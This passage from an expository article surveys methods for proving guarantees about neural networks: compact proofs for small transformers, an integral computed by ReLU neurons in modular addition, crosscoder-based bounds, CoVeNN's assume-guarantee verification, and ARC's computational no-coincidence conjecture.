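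The last two proofs save no arithmetic at this size, but would in larger networks. Even the best sub-cubic proof guarantees 25 percentage points less accuracy than the cubic proof, though it uses one-sixteenth of the arithmetic.

Gross and colleagues could explain much of the remaining loss. The table of attention scores is a 64-by-64 matrix, and a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. Replacing the matrix with that pattern causes little error. But computing the whole matrix means multiplying several smaller ones, which the shortest proofs are meant to avoid. When the researchers simplified each of those matrices and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They call such leftovers structureless noise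 and consider them a key obstacle.

The theorem behind each proof holds for every network of this architecture, including networks that work differently. A mistaken interpretation therefore leads to a weak bound, not a false one, which protects this method from the errors that Méloux and colleagues describe. Proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy where attention was closer to the single pattern. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means.

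### Neurons that compute an integral

The transformers in that study had no ReLU neurons, which cause most of the difficulty for verifiers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. It adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but they could check the ReLU layer only by trying every input.

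Yip and colleagues found that this layer approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2s - t), for φ from -π to π.

Here 2s is the angle for the sum of the two inputs and t is the angle for a possible answer, so the result is largest when the answer is right. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, at its own value of φ. These values of φ are spread roughly evenly, and the phase in each neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the phase in its input weights, as the formula requires.

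Basic calculus then bounds the error. After Yip and colleagues separate out a part that they can handle exactly, the slope of the curve is at most 2, so with n equal, evenly spaced rectangles the total error is at most 2π²/n. For n = 100 that is about 0.2, which is informative because the integral has an average size of about 0.42. With fewer than about 47 neurons, the bound would exceed that average and be uninformative. The neurons in a trained network are less evenly spaced, which loosens the bound.

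Computing this bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, without running the network on all 59² input pairs. The result covers the output of one layer, not the accuracy of the whole network. Still, it shows that if someone recognizes what a hundred ReLUs compute together, a proof can treat them as one object and avoid splitting on their phases. Modular addition is a favourable case because it has a simple formula.

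### Compact proofs for language models

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies handwritten proofs as the main bottleneck and proposes a way to automate them. A crosscoder is an auxiliary model that describes the activations in all layers of a network with one list of features. The paper gives a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. If ε is the error in one layer, the bound for the next is

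K·ε + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound after ten layers is 0.01 × (2^10 - 1), or about 10.

On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the recipe gives meaningful bounds for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. When only the strongest feature at each neuron was kept, a crosscoder trained with the penalty retained 63 per cent of its full performance, compared with 10 per cent for one trained without it. The penalty makes the proof's assumptions more accurate, but they are still far from accurate enough.

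*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing network verifiers to find circuits in vision models automatically, with guarantees that hold over continuous regions of inputs. The method is closer to ordinary local verification and doesn't need a person to name the circuit's function.

AI systems could take over much of the remaining human work. Agents already describe neurons, and in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for detecting harmful text. Those neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. AI systems may also be able to write the proofs, since GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the main ideas for Liew's theorem on multipliers. Nobody would need to trust the AI's understanding of the network, because a program can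 compute the bound and a proof assistant can check the general argument. But AI systems can't help if no short proof exists, and Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up across layers.

### Cutting a network into pieces

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a proof into parts and does not require knowing what any neuron means. Duong et al. illustrate their tool, CoVeNN, on a small network cut into two pieces, with two neurons at the cut. An ordinary verifier first computes ranges for these neurons, from -5 to 5 and from -10 to 10, which are correct but too wide to prove the property on the second piece. Sampling inputs suggests much narrower ranges, from -2 to 2 and from -4 to 4, but these may miss rare values. CoVeNN then tries intermediate ranges, from -3 to 3 and from -5 to 5.

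The verifier cannot prove this guess, but its failed attempt still proves weaker bounds. If it tried to show that the first neuron is at least -3 and fell short by 1, it has proved that the neuron is at least -4. CoVeNN thus obtains valid ranges of -4 to 4 and -7 to 7, which are narrow enough to finish the proof.

The largest network in the experiments had 110 layers, about a million neurons and 706,000 parameters. CoVeNN cut it into three pieces and proved 13 of 20 robustness properties. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN proved none, because on every property they ran out of time or exceeded the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Across all seven networks, CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 properties with NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier, while NeuralSAT alone proved 14 and α,β-CROWN proved 11. Without the step that narrows the ranges, CoVeNN proved 45.

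CoVeNN's gain comes from using less memory, not from speed. On the smallest residual network, where NeuralSAT fit in the graphics card's memory, CoVeNN made no cut and proved the same number of properties. Cutting also adds some work. A card with much more memory would therefore narrow the gap between the two tools, although Duong et al. observe that networks grow faster than graphics card memory.

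These pieces have worse interfaces than the units of a processor. Separate ranges don't capture how neurons vary together, so a cut after the ReLUs of the two-neuron network would make y ≤ 2 impossible to prove. The ranges also apply only to one property near one input, so each new image requires new ranges. Intel's specification of an adder, by contrast, covered all its inputs, and the team could reuse the strategy on later processors. CoVeNN places its cuts where few values cross and where each piece fits in memory, without looking for parts with their own function.

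A whole network inside a larger system is a closer counterpart to a processor unit. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network from a safety requirement for the system. The Vehicle language translates that specification into a loss for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for a proof assistant. People then use the proof assistant to prove that the rest of the system is safe if the network meets the specification. Dividing the proof this way reuses hardware engineers' methods, but the verifier must still handle the network as one piece.

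### The no-coincidence conjecture

The hope behind compact proofs is that when a network does something striking, there is a reason short enough to check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has tried to make this precise. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have an explanation.

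ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Property P(C) holds if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. With n = 5, there are 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros. If their outputs were random, each output would have a 1 in 32 chance of ending in five zeros, so on average 32 would. The chance that none did would be less than one in ten trillion.

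The conjecture is that some fast checking program, given a circuit and a string of advice, meets two conditions:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the program accept
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as the reason. It is weaker than a proof because the program may wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property. A program that never did so would give short certificates for unsatisfiable formulas, since one can write any SAT formula as a circuit of this kind. Most complexity theorists doubt that such certificates always exist. So even if the conjecture is true, a circuit the program accepts could still have a counterexample, which a proof of safety is meant to rule out.

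The conjecture is open. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, it implies much stronger versions of itself. The conjecture also depends on random circuits behaving as if their outputs were random. Jacob Hilton of ARC considers this very likely, because it follows from a much stronger conjecture in cryptography, and says that ARC would probably have to abandon the principle if it were false.

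One objection is that some facts are true by chance, and arbitrary statements far outnumber natural ones. Hilton replies that the principle allows for this by counting the bits needed to specify a statement. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and only a much larger number of true statements would need explaining.

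Circuits also differ greatly from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for a version of the conjecture about networks. They prove that wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is non-linear and averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only after that average is subtracted. Random networks that meet it could serve as the baseline for identifying a coincidence. Trained networks would still differ from these random ones, and the conjecture doesn't provide a way to find the advice. Multipliers have short proofs that solvers cannot find, and the advice could likewise exist but be too hard to find.

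The structureless noise in compact proofs is another difficulty. Small random errors usually cancel, so it is unsurprising when they cancel in a particular network, and the principle does not imply that there is a reason. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates that treat unexplained errors as typical.

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has aimed to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling allows, according to its *Competing with sampling*. Its work now relies on the "matching sampling principle". *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, describes this principle as a conjecture that a method based on the network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as sampling. Such a method could be very valuable for rare failures, which sampling almost never encounters. However, it would estimate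 how often a network fails rather than prove, as a verifier does, that it never fails.
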